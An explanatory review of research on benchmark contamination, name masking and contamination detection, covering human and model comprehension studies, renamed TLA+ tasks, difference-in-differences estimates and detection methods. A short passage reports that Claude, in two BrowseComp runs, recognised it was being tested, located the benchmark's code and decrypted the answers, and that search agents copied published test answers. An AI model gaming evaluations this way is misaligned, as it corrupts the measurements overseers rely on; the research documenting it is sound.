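Researchers can estimate how much harder a task becomes without its original names by giving both versions to people who have not memorised the test. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 computer science students to predict the output of short programs, some with their original variable names and others with meaningless ones. No student saw two versions of the same program.

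The students were right 40.46% of the time with the original names and 38.68% with the meaningless ones. With about 120 answers per version, the standard error of that difference is around 6 points, so the true drop in accuracy could be zero or several points. The effect on time was clearer, with students averaging 140 seconds on the original programs and about a minute longer on the altered ones, some of which also had a scrambled structure. With enough time, people can apparently make up for much of the difficulty.

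Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave the same programs to seven small language models. The table shows results for the students and three of the models. The misleading names came from unrelated programs, so they looked plausible but suggested the wrong purpose.

| | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.46% | 38.68% | 38.02% |
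| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6% | 23.4% | 12.4% |

Meaningless names barely affected the two strongest models, and Llama did better with them. Le and colleagues suggest that removing familiar names may discourage superficial pattern matching. Misleading names lowered the two strongest models' scores by 11 to 12 points and the students' by about 2. The test used only 20 programs, so the individual figures are rough, but they suggest that a substitute name with associations of its own can lower accuracy more than a neutral label.

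In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much unfamiliar text lowers scores in a different setting. They took 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, where school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. Experts then swapped the letters of each language in ways that kept its rules intact. This disguises the whole language, not just its names, but serves the same purpose as masking. The best models' scores fell from around 0.59 to 0.48.

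The researchers also randomly assigned 172 people to an original or a disguised version of six easier puzzles. Those given the disguised version scored 5.7 points lower. On the same puzzles, the models' scores fell by 8.6 points on average, and the scores of models trained to reason at length fell by 5.8. The fall for these reasoning models is not evidence of memory, because the strangeness of the text lowered people's scores by about as much.

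### When the grader expects a name the model never saw

Grading can account for most of a fall in accuracy. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) showed this with TLA+, a language engineers use to describe how a system may behave so that software can search the description for design errors. In the test, a model reads an English description of a system and writes a TLA+ specification for it. A program called TLC then explores every state that a small version of the system can reach and checks whether the required properties hold.

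The researchers took 111 tasks from an existing benchmark and replaced every name the original author had chosen with a random one of the same length. They changed the English descriptions to match and confirmed with TLC that each renamed reference specification still worked. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5, both since succeeded by newer models, wrote five specifications for each version of each task. Claude's accuracy fell from 28.3% to 18.2%, and GPT-5's from 9.2% to 7.0%.

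Claude's loss of more than a third of its correct answers does not by itself show that it had memorised the benchmark, though that would be the usual reading. The benchmark checks a specification with a configuration file, which lists the properties to test by name. In one task, several processes must all reach a barrier before any can continue. The original file lists `TypeOK` and `BarrierProperty` for TLC to check, and the renamed file lists `Octvcq` and `Bvwcdylhaazalut`. The English description contains none of these names, so a model has no way to know that it must use them.

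Of the 111 tasks, 78 required at least one name that the description left out. A model could sometimes guess a missing name when the original names were used, because 77 of the 333 hidden names follow TLA+ conventions, as `TypeOK` does, but it could not guess a random string. The table separates these 78 tasks from the other 33 and compares two ways of grading Claude's answers.

| Claude Opus 4.8 | Original names | New names | Fall in points (95% interval) |
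|---|---|---|---|
| All 111 tasks, graded by name | 28.3% | 18.2% | 10.1 (5.0 to 15.7) |
| 78 tasks with a hidden name | 11.3% | 0.0% | 11.3 |
| 33 tasks with every name stated | 68.5% | 61.2% | 7.3 (−2.4 to 18.2) |
| 90 tasks, graded by name | 31.8% | 21.3% | 10.4 (4.7 to 16.9) |
| Same 90 tasks, graded by behaviour | 38.4% | 35.3% | 3.1 (−0.9 to 7.3) |

The tasks with hidden names account for about 8 of the 10 points that Claude lost overall. To grade by behaviour, software tries to pair the variables in the model's specification with those in the reference, then checks whether either system can do anything the other does not allow. It ignores property names. For the barrier task, all five of Claude's specifications with new names failed the original grading and passed this one. Under grading by behaviour, GPT-5's fall on the same 90 tasks shrank from 2.4 points to zero, with 10.9% correct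 in both versions.

Grading by behaviour also has faults. It accepted all 90 renamed reference specifications and rejected all 105 deliberately broken ones, but the researchers had kept only broken specifications that TLC could tell apart from the originals. The software can also reject a correct specification that organises its variables differently. If every answer that passed only the original grading also counts as correct, Claude's fall is 5.1 points and GPT-5's is 0.4. This count is probably too generous, because the original grading lets a model define a property such as `TypeOK` as always true. Either way, at least half of Claude's fall came from the grading.

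Bisharat and colleagues also looked for signs of memory more directly by showing Claude the first 40% of each published specification, telling it where the file came from, and asking it to continue. Claude reproduced at least 50 tokens in a row for 46 of the 111 files. However, it did the same for 25 renamed copies, which exist nowhere online, because TLA+ files share a lot of standard text. The 46 tasks lost 8.7 points after renaming, while the other 65 lost 11.1. If remembered files had caused the fall, one would expect the 46 to have lost more.

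The randomness of the names also seemed to have little effect on Claude's score. On 61 tasks that the researchers could also rename with meaningful words, Claude scored 39.0% with random names and 37.7% with meaningful ones under behavioural grading. Given the margin of error, the true difference could be several points in either direction.

### Comparing seen and unseen items

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what Claude and GPT-5 trained on, so the remaining 3 points could come from memory, unfamiliar names or chance. To separate memory from the other causes, Bisharat and colleagues trained their own copies of two open models. They split the 111 test tasks at random into halves of 55 and 56, then trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on each half plus the same 292 other tasks. They did the same with two copies of Gemma 4 31B. Only one copy of each model had therefore trained on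 any given test task.

Let *c<sub>s</sub>* be the share of correct answers on task *s* with the original names and *r<sub>s</sub>* the share with new names. The difference in differences is

DiD = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*s*</sub> [(*c<sub>s</sub>* − *r<sub>s</sub>*)<sub>seen</sub> − (*c<sub>s</sub>* − *r<sub>s</sub>*)<sub>unseen</sub>].

The first bracket is the fall in accuracy for the copy trained on the task, and the second is the fall for the copy that was not. The example below uses invented round numbers.

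| Items | With names | Without names | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Unseen | 50% | 42% | 8 points |

Memory of the test items cannot explain the 8-point fall on unseen items. If the other effects of name removal also lower accuracy on seen items by 8 points, memory of the items accounts for the remaining 7 points of the 15-point fall there. Someone who looked only at the seen items might have attributed all 15 points to memorisation.

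In the real experiment, graded by behaviour, the differences were smaller.

| Model | Fall on seen tasks | Fall on unseen tasks | DiD (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 8.2 points | 4.9 points | 3.3 (−0.2 to 7.3) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.9 points | 1.3 points | 3.6 (−0.9 to 8.2) |

Both intervals include zero, so the accuracy scores alone don't show that renaming removed any memory. But Qwen's fall on unseen tasks is reliably above zero. Longer answers don't explain this fall, even though random names break into more tokens and the researchers cut answers off at 1,024 tokens. On the 43 tasks where no answer hit the limit, the fall on unseen tasks was even larger, at 9.8 points.

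The researchers did detect memory with a more sensitive measure, the log-probability that the model assigned to each token of a task's reference specification. Training on a task raised Qwen's average log-probability by 0.34 with the original names but only by 0.18 with new ones. This gap of 0.16 was in the same direction for all 110 tasks they could test. The gap was still 0.07 when they counted only tokens outside the renamed words, so the new names also made the surrounding text harder to recall.

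About half of the gain remained after the renaming. The difference in differences measures only the memory that new names disrupt, and a model may still recognise a test item from its other words. In the invented example, the model still scores 3 points higher on seen items after name removal (45% against 42%). If the two sets were equally hard to begin with, those 3 points are also due to memory, and having seen the items raised accuracy by 10 points, not 7.

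These models had trained on each task three times, including the English description used in the test. When the researchers trained on the specification files alone, which is closer to what a public code collection would contain, they measured no reliable effect on accuracy. They also used only one random split and one training run per copy, so the intervals leave out some of the uncertainty.

### What the subtraction assumes

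*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) used the method earlier to follow models over the course of training, and it states the main assumption. If a model had not been trained on the seen items, its results on them would have changed in the same way, on average, as its results on the unseen ones. For name removal, this means that accuracy on both sets would have fallen by the same number of points if the model had memorised nothing. Bisharat and colleagues had good reason to assume this, because they split the tasks at random and used every task both as a seen item and as an unseen one.

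The assumption is less safe for items that happen to be old or new. Older questions may be easier, contain more names or come from different sources. The estimate also depends on whether losses are compared in points or percentages. The unseen items in the invented example lost 8 of their 50 points, or 16%. If name removal makes every set lose 16% of its correct answers instead of 8 points, the seen items should lose 9.6 points even without memory, which leaves 5.4 points to attribute to memory instead of 7.

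Training on the seen items must also not help with the unseen ones. The evidence mostly suggests that it doesn't. *Hubble* (2025) planted test questions in the training data of its own models. On three tests, even a single copy of a question raised accuracy on it, but the models were mostly no better, and sometimes worse, at other questions from the same test.

Comparing seen and unseen items can also help to interpret a small fall in accuracy. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed all the nouns from pairs of sentences and asked models whether one sentence followed from the other. On MNLI, an old and widely copied test, models that answered directly kept 36 to 72% of their performance above chance. On ANLI, whose makers had tried to exclude easy cues, they kept only 14 to 29%. One possible explanation is that the models remembered MNLI.

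The researchers found no sign of memorisation when they searched a public collection of training text for the first sentence of each pair. Across 80 comparisons, items that appeared in the collection were no more robust on average than the others. They then wrote 368 new items, some in MNLI's style and some without its best-known cues. All eight models kept more of their performance on the items in MNLI's style (50 to 75%) than on those without the cues (37 to 57%). No model could have memorised either set, so shortcuts in the wording are the better explanation. A model that does well after name removal may likewise be using a matching cue.

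### Separating knowledge of people from memory of questions

The difference in differences isolates contamination because entity knowledge affects both seen and unseen items. Removing Messi's name makes a model's knowledge of his career harder to use on both, so subtracting one fall in accuracy from the other cancels out that effect. In the invented example, all 8 points lost on unseen items could come from entity knowledge.

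To measure entity knowledge, a test-maker has to compare people the model has learned a lot about with people it has learned little or nothing about. For example, half of the unseen items could be about famous footballers and half about obscure ones.

| Unseen items | With names | Without names | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous players | 56% | 44% | 12 points |
| Obscure players | 44% | 40% | 4 points |
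| Average | 50% | 42% | 8 points |

The extra 8 points lost on famous players are an estimate of how much the model's greater knowledge of them raised its accuracy. The estimate may be too low, since ShadowBench found that large models also have considerable knowledge of obscure people. It may also be too high, because an obscure name is already unfamiliar, so replacing it with "Player A" adds less difficulty than replacing "Messi" does.

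Invented people avoid the first problem. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, generated two versions of a large collection of linked documents, with the same facts and sentences but different names. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist, became Caleb Ardent, and Toronto became Metrovale. Related names still match, so the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. Models answered parallel questions about both versions, and the researchers calculated what they call the knowledge advantage gap:

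KA = *P*<sub>real</sub> − *P*<sub>invented</sub>,

where *P* is performance with each set of names. When a model has no documents to read, it should do no better than chance on the invented names, so the gap shows how much it can recall about the real ones. When it can consult the documents, both versions supply the facts it needs. Gu and colleagues found that access to the documents reduced the gap but did not close it. The questions were newly generated for both versions, which makes remembered test items an unlikely explanation for what was left.

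Khouja and colleagues made rough versions of both comparisons with their language puzzles. They obtained five puzzles from the 2025 competition before anyone had put them online. Swapping the letters lowered scores on these by about as much as on the published ones, so memory of the puzzles cannot fully explain the fall. Scores also tended to fall most for well-documented languages, by 0.57 to 0.59 for puzzles in Japanese, Finnish and Italian. At the two hardest levels, the fall grew reliably with the language's number of speakers. This suggests that models had been using information learned about the languages, much as they use information about a famous person.

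### Forecasts that nobody could have remembered

Testing a model on texts written after its knowledge cutoff also rules out some kinds of memory. Wu and colleagues used such texts to examine a common assumption in finance, that masking makes a model's predictions worse because the model can no longer remember what happened next. They took 2,488 earnings calls from November 2023 to December 2024 and asked GPT-4o mini how likely each company was to have its credit rating downgraded within a year. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so it could not have learned the outcomes.

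The model read each call in its original form, with ordinary placeholders, and after the more thorough masking with repeated rewriting. The researchers then compared its answers with the actual downgrades, allowing for company finances, industry and date. A rise of one standard deviation in the model's score went with a rise in the chance of a downgrade of

- 6.1 percentage points for the original text,
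- 4.7 points for the text with placeholders,
- 4.9 points for the thoroughly masked text.

All three scores were useful, but masking weakened the prediction by about a fifth. When the researchers put the original and a masked score into the same statistical model, the original remained a strong predictor and the masked one added nothing detectable. Two other models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, gave broadly similar results. Masking weakened the relationship by only about 6% when the task was to judge the tone of a call and relate it to the share price that day.

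To look for remembered outcomes directly, Wu and colleagues added calls from the year before the cutoff. They estimated

*Y* = *d*<sub>0</sub> + *d*<sub>1</sub>*S* + *d*<sub>2</sub>*P* + *d*<sub>3</sub>(*S* × *P*) + *e*,

where *Y* is 1 if a downgrade followed and 0 if not, *S* is the model's score, *P* is 1 for calls before the cutoff, and *e* is the error. The term *d*<sub>3</sub> shows whether the score predicts better before the cutoff than after it. It should be positive if the model remembers outcomes and zero if it does not, provided that the relationship between calls and downgrades is otherwise stable.

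For the original text, *d*<sub>3</sub> was −0.005, or half a percentage point in the wrong direction, and the masked versions gave similar results. A downgrade within a year of an October 2023 call could fall well after the cutoff, so the researchers repeated the test with downgrades within three months and again found no positive effect. But the estimates are imprecise. The standard error for the original text is about 1.6 points, so the one-year test could have missed an advantage of 2 or 3 points from memory. For share prices, *d*<sub>3</sub> was clearly negative, which neither memory nor its absence would produce. Wu and colleagues sensibly conclude that the stability assumption failed there and that the test was uninformative.

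They describe what masking removed as information loss, but that covers two things. Their software hid numbers and dates as well as names, and a reader needs a company's debt figures to judge its credit. When they left only numbers unmasked, the effect recovered from 4.7 to 5.8 points. It recovered just as much when they left only the names of companies, people and other organisations unmasked. A company's name adds little to the financial information in the call, so the second recovery probably reflects what the model already knew about the company. The cutoff doesn't rule out this entity knowledge, only memory of what happened later.

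### Missing evidence and altered reading

Wu and colleagues also examined how masking changed the model's judgement. They asked GPT-4o mini to rate each call on ten factors that the rating agency S&P uses, such as cash flow and competitive position, and to support each rating with an exact quotation. They then matched the quotations from the original and masked versions.

When placeholders replaced the names, the model sometimes cited a different passage or none. For competitive position, it gave a rating about as often as before but repeated only 34% of its original quotations. In other cases, it cited the same passage but rated it differently, usually as a sign of higher risk. Risk ratings for cash flow and debt, for example, rose by about three to four points on a 100-point scale.

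To divide the loss between missing evidence and altered reading, the researchers built two artificial mixtures. One used the passages from the masked version but kept the original ratings wherever both versions cited the same passage. The other used the original passages but took the masked ratings for the shared ones. Let *V* be how much of the variation in downgrades each set of ratings explains. The part of the loss due to missing evidence is

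½[(*V*<sub>original</sub> − *V*<sub>new passages</sub>) + (*V*<sub>new ratings</sub> − *V*<sub>masked</sub>)].

This averages the loss in accuracy from changing the passages first and from changing them second, because the order can affect the result. Missing or replaced evidence accounted for 40.6% of the loss with placeholders and 41.3% with thorough masking. The rest, nearly three fifths in each case, came from reading the same evidence differently.

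The exact shares are somewhat uncertain, because a model may cite different passages in two runs on the same text, and part of the apparent change in evidence could be this ordinary variation. The altered readings are still a useful warning for anyone who masks a reasoning test, because a sentence such as the layoff announcement can keep almost all of its words after masking and still mean less to a careful reader.

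### Controls for a sound test

Five controls would make it much easier to tell why a score fell.

1. **Human solvers.** Different people should get the original and altered versions, at random, as in the trial with the language puzzles but not the check on television scripts. People who know the subject should be analysed separately, since they can lose recall as well.

2. **Several sets of new names.** One set may happen to be confusing or helpful. Khouja and colleagues used up to six letter swaps per puzzle, and some of them raised scores on puzzles in Navajo and Tadaksahak, a language of Mali. GPT-5 scored 0.48 on average over the disguised puzzles but only 0.29 when the researchers counted its worst version of each question.

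3. **Unseen items.** New questions, or texts from after the knowledge cutoff, show how much accuracy falls without memory of the test. They should include famous, obscure and invented people, so that entity knowledge does not pass for the cost of unfamiliar names.

4. **Grading that ignores names.** The grader should accept any consistent name for the right answer, or the question should state every name it requires. It should also check whether the model has started to favour one option. After Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items, up from 52%. Its raw accuracy suggested that it had kept 22% of its performance above chance, but the figure was 49% once they corrected for this preference.

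5. **Paired intervals.** The original and altered questions come in pairs, and the margin of error should reflect that. Suppose a model's accuracy on 200 questions falls from 80% to 74%. Treated as two separate samples, the 6-point fall has a 95% interval of about −2 to 14 points, so it could be chance. But if 16 answers changed from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, the standard error of the paired difference is √(20 − 12²/200)/200, or 2.2 points. The interval is then about 2 to 10 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

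## How test questions get into training data and how this is detected

To separate a model's memory of a test from the other effects of removing names, a researcher has to know which questions the model has already seen. Bisharat and colleagues knew because they did the training themselves. With most commercial models, only the developer has the training data. Everyone else has to look for copies of the questions on the web or infer contamination from the model's behaviour.

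### From a public test to the training data

Models learn mostly from web text, and most benchmarks are on the web. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list four ways test questions get into training data. A web crawler can collect the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and worked solutions that repeat the questions. Developers can include similar questions in the smaller datasets used to train a model to follow instructions. They can also deliberately train on a test to get a higher score.

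Sometimes the material was online before the benchmark existed. MMMU-Pro, which tests models on questions about images, draws on university exams, textbooks and quiz sites. In April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported that many of the images were in its training data, mainly from textbooks, homework-help sites and large collections of documents. The company left MMMU-Pro out of its published results because it could not determine how much this had affected the score.

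A copy of a test question can be a paraphrase or a translation. A Finnish translation of the Messi question would share few words with the original except the names. Those names may connect the translation to the test question, since Yona and colleagues found that the names of Paris in different languages led to the same cell in a model.

### Equivalent questions

Training data can also contain a question that asks the same thing as a test question but shares few of its words. This is called soft contamination, and it can happen without a leak. For example, one problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, is to flatten a nested list, and many programmers have written code for that without seeing MBPP.

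In 2026, researchers looked for such equivalents in the training data of Olmo 3, which Ai2 has made public. They converted every test question and training text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close two lists *a* and *b* were by their cosine similarity,

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. A language model then judged whether the closest training texts were equivalent to the question. All of the MBPP problems had at least one equivalent among the 100 closest texts, as did 75.9% of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The search covered only 1% of the data from the main stage of training, so the CodeForces figure is probably too low. The researchers also found exact copies of 70% of a set of logic puzzles, ZebraLogic, in the data for a later stage.

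The researchers found no equivalents of the questions in MuSR, the test with invented stories, which made it suitable for an experiment. They trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of MuSR's 250 questions. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on that half, and by just as much on the other half, but hardly changed on True Detective, another test about solving mysteries. The model had apparently learned how to answer MuSR questions in particular, although part of the gain may have come from the training answers, which included reasoning written by a stronger model.

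This is a problem for the difference in differences, which assumes that training on the seen questions does not help with the unseen ones. Here it helped equally with both, so the method would have shown almost no effect from training that raised accuracy by 20 points. Soft contamination can also remain after names are removed. A question about Player A is equivalent to the original question about Messi, so a model trained on the original may do better on the masked version without recalling any names.

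### Answers found during the test

An AI agent with web access can find the answer to a test question while taking the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, using three agents from the search company Perplexity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test from the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face for about 3.4% of questions. In one case, an agent discarded its own calculation and used the published answer.

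The researchers then blocked Hugging Face and repeated the affected questions. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which cannot be due to a difference in difficulty because the questions were the same. Across the whole exam, the drop is at most half a percentage point, which matters mainly when leading models' scores are very close. Blocking one site also leaves copies on other sites accessible. Accuracy on the exam was lower when the agents could use only pages from before its release, so later pages on other sites may have helped as well.

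In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for contamination beyond Hugging Face. They checked whether an agent's search results pointed to a benchmark, whether the agent opened a page with the question, and whether that page also gave the answer. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent Tongyi Deep Research opened a page with both question and answer for 24% of questions. Its working answer was right 19% of the time just before it read such a page and 79% just after, although the researchers counted steps with no answer yet as wrong.

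The headline estimate, that contamination raises scores by up to 4%, is less convincing. It comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam and seems to be the gap between the agent's score on all of them (24.8%) and its score on those where no search result pointed to a benchmark (20.8%). The second group leaves out some of the questions, so the two may differ in difficulty. The agent's searches turned up an answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could raise its score by 2 points at most.

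Frequent exposure to test questions and answers can also have little effect on a score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions, but scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

Names probably make these pages easier to find. An agent that searches for "Messi" and "Barcelona" will find his biography and perhaps a quiz with the same question, whereas a search for "Player A" and "Club B" is unlikely to find either. Other details can still serve as search terms, as the founders' employers and universities probably did in VCBench. Neither study of search-time contamination compared questions with and without names, so the size of this effect is unknown.

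An agent may even look for the test itself. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* summarises Anthropic's account of a test with 1,266 problems that require finding obscure information online. In 11 cases, the answer came from benchmark material, mostly ordinary leaks in papers and blog posts. In two runs, however, Claude inferred that it might be taking a test, worked out which one, found the benchmark's code and decrypted the answers.

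### Searching for copies

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test questions. A program splits each question into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and flags the question if enough of them appear in one place in the data. This method misses paraphrases and translations, and the search for equivalents in Olmo 3's data shows how much it can miss. Both kinds of search require access to the training data.

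Without access to the training data, Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web. They took nine questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, and entered the first 150 characters of each into a search engine. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five results and the correct answer also appeared there. This flagged 13.8% of the 513 questions. The rate for philosophy was 66.7%, but that was six of only nine questions.

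Finding a question on the web does not show that a model trained on it, or that training on it helped. The paper also calculates an "estimated performance gain" of 3 to 5.4 points by multiplying the model's reported accuracy by the share of flagged questions and then by 0.4, but it does not measure the gain. For science and mathematics, the calculation is 0.74 × 0.181 × 0.4, or 5.4 points.

### Likelihood and published order

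Another group of methods uses the probabilities that a model gives to the words of a question. Text from the training data should contain few words that the model considers very unlikely. In the method called Min-K%, a tester records the probability of every token and averages the logarithms of the lowest ones:

score(*x*) = (1/|*L*|) Σ<sub>*i* ∈ *L*</sub> log *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>* | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*i*−1</sub>),

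where *L* is the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. A score above a chosen threshold suggests that the model has seen the text.

These detection tests require access to token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that such tests scored about 0.73 on a contaminated model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and did worse after further training.

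Entity knowledge can also produce a false alarm. Suppose someone writes a new sentence about Messi's move from Barcelona to Paris Saint-Germain. The model will give a high probability to the name of the new club because its training data covered the transfer, even though the data did not include that sentence.

One way around this is to test whether a model prefers the order in which a benchmark's questions were published. The order is usually arbitrary, so a model that has not seen the file should have no preference. The tester joins the questions into one long text, records its total probability, then shuffles the questions and repeats the measurement many times. If *m* of *n* shuffled versions are at least as probable as the published one, the *p*-value is

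(1 + *m*) / (1 + *n*).

If the model assigns none of 99 shuffled versions as high a probability as the original order, the p-value is 0.01. Every version contains the same names, so the model's knowledge of those people should largely cancel out. But this test also needs token probabilities, and it can only detect training on the questions in their published order. It won't detect a paraphrase or a single leaked question, and it can give a false alarm if the questions are in a predictable order, such as alphabetical.

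### Completing a question

A tester who can see only a model's answers can give it the start of a question and ask it to continue. If the model reproduces the rest word for word, the question was probably in its training data. Xu, Hu and colleagues (*Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, 2025) gave three small models the name of the benchmark, five examples and an MMLU question without its answer options. The models reproduced all the options exactly for 6.5 to 7.0% of questions.

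The three models reproduced the options of between 909 and 982 MMLU test questions, and accuracy on those questions was 47.2% lower on average than on the rest. Xu and colleagues conclude that models can learn a question by rote without learning the material. A simpler explanation may be that most of these questions come from one subject, moral scenarios, which has 895 test questions. They all have the same four options, such as "Wrong, Not wrong", which a model could copy from the examples, and the scenarios are difficult for small models.

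Reddy M and Karmakar tried two easier versions of the test. In one, a model had to supply a missing wrong option and needed to match only half of its words. In the other, it had to fill in the question's longest word, which had been removed. Together these tests flagged 72.5% of the MMLU questions, which Reddy M and Karmakar present as strong evidence of memorisation. But they compared the results with random guessing, and someone who knows biology can often fill in a missing word in a biology question they have never seen.

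DeepSeek-R1 never reproduced a missing word or option exactly, but it had the highest rate of partial matches, at 76.6%. In a related experiment on multiple-choice questions, it scored only 29.2%, which is low for a strong reasoning model and close to the 25% expected from guessing. These results suggest that the software misread the model's answers, which seems more likely than the paper's explanation for the partial matches, a special form of memorisation.

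That experiment also tested the effect of names. GPT-4o rewrote 100 MMLU questions in different words, and then with descriptions in place of the names of people and things. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 56.4% with new wording and 54.5% with descriptions. New wording therefore accounts for 5.1 of the 7.0 points lost, and descriptions for the other 1.9. These figures are uncertain because the paper's breakdown by subject gives 66.0% for the original questions rather than 61.5%.

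### Filling in a hidden name

The name cloze, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a test that needs only a model's answers. A tester hides a proper name in a passage and asks the model to supply it. A name is usually harder to guess than an ordinary word, so a correct answer is meant to show that the model has seen the passage.

*Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' results on texts they had probably seen with their results on texts they could not have seen. The study used about 100 scientific papers from 2020 and 100 from November 2024 or later, along with the 2020 and 2025 versions of about 200 Wikipedia articles. The table shows how often each model supplied the hidden name.

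| Model | Papers, older → newer | Wikipedia, 2020 → 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% → 50.0% | 80.3% → 80.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% → 60.4% | 87.8% → 80.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0% → 38.5% | 70.0% → 65.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.8% → 30.2% | 51.6% → 51.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.8% → 38.5% | 69.0% → 65.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% → 34.4% | 54.9% → 58.7% |

GPT-4o correctly filled in half of the hidden names in papers written after its training, so a correct name is poor evidence that a model has seen a passage. The name cloze scored between 0.48 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Three other methods that use only a model's answers scored no higher than 0.57. The Wikipedia comparison is particularly weak because much of an article may have stayed the same between 2020 and 2025. Janicki and colleagues also had to assume that the models had trained on the older texts.

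When researchers hid every name in a passage from a scientific paper, all six models were better at supplying the names from older papers. GPT-4o supplied 39.5% of the names in older papers and 31.6% in newer ones. The researchers consider this their best evidence of memorisation, but the models' knowledge of the named entities could also explain it. A paper from 2025 may name software or datasets that did not exist when a model's training ended, and no model can supply a name it has never encountered.

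The name cloze and the re-identification test are the same procedure. When GPT-4o identified Ethan Allen as the company in a masked earnings call, Lopez-Lira and colleagues concluded that the masking had failed. A tester using the name cloze could have taken the same answer as evidence that the model had memorised the call. The answer alone cannot show whether the model remembered the text or worked out the company from its knowledge of the furniture business.

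### Accuracy after the knowledge cutoff

A tester can also compare a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its knowledge cutoff. If accuracy falls at the cutoff, the usual explanation is that the model had seen the older questions. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) found in *Test of Time: Rethinking Temporal Signal of Benchmark Contamination* that the result depends on how the questions are written. Their paper is unrelated to the similarly named benchmark with the Chelsea coaches.

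A model wrote 1,643 questions, each requiring several steps of reasoning, from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. A second set of questions consists of the papers' abstracts with terms blanked out. A third set, for further comparison, was made the same way from abstracts in an earlier benchmark called RealMath.

| Questions | Models tested | Change after the cutoff, in points |
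|---|---|---|
| Reasoning questions written by a model | Eight models | +2.2 on average |
| Blanks in abstracts of the same papers | o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout | −0.7, −2.3, −1.5 |
| Blanks in RealMath abstracts | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.8, −5.3, −3.5 |

Zhang, Dev and colleagues then used Olmo 2, another model with public training data, to study 40 papers known to be in that data. They estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the reasoning questions. A steady score after the cutoff is therefore not evidence that a model never saw the source. Rewriting may have made the source harder to recall or less useful.

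A drop in scores after the cutoff is also ambiguous. Several of the differences in the table are small. Some of the blanks also replace names, so newer abstracts may be harder because they mention less familiar people and methods. Models can also use nearby text to fill in a blank. In one published example, the blank replaces the name of an "insertion algorithm", and the next sentence mentions "the Berele insertion process", so a model can copy "Berele" without having memorized the paper.

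### What one developer reports

Developers can search their own training data, and some of the results appear in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported finding most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, in the training data. It then changed 100 of the questions, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude scored higher on the changed questions than on the originals, as did models from Google and OpenAI. Memorised answers would not have helped with the changed questions, so memory probably added little to the original score, unless the changes also made the questions easier.

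For SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, Anthropic had Claude compare each model's solution with the published one and estimate the probability that the model had memorised the published solution. Anthropic then removed the problems with the most suspicious solutions, which made up 8 to 15% of each version of the test. This reduced the new model's lead over its predecessor by at most 3.5 points. On the best-known version, the lead was originally 13.1 points. The check works only if memorised solutions resemble the published ones closely enough for Claude to notice.

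On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information, Claude Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with web access and 24.0% without web access or time to reason before answering. Some answers in the second condition still contained long deductions, so Anthropic considers the 15.1% accuracy among short answers a better upper limit on memorisation. That figure includes both leaked answers the model had memorised and answers it could give from ordinary knowledge of the people and places in the question.

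By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had reported a score of 91.3% on 49 mathematics problems from papers posted in June 2026. The models' knowledge cutoff is also June 2026, and Anthropic had not checked whether the papers were in the training data. For Humanity's Last Exam, the company blocked websites known to discuss the test, had another model read the transcripts, and marked any answer taken from such a source as wrong. These cards come from one company and are not evidence of what other developers do.

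### A new question about Messi

None of these methods is designed to detect entity knowledge. The table shows the result each would probably give for a new, unpublished question about Messi.

| Method | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Search for copies | No copies, though many articles describe the transfer |
| Likelihood | Possibly a false alarm, because the model can predict the clubs |
| Published order | No result, since there is only one question |
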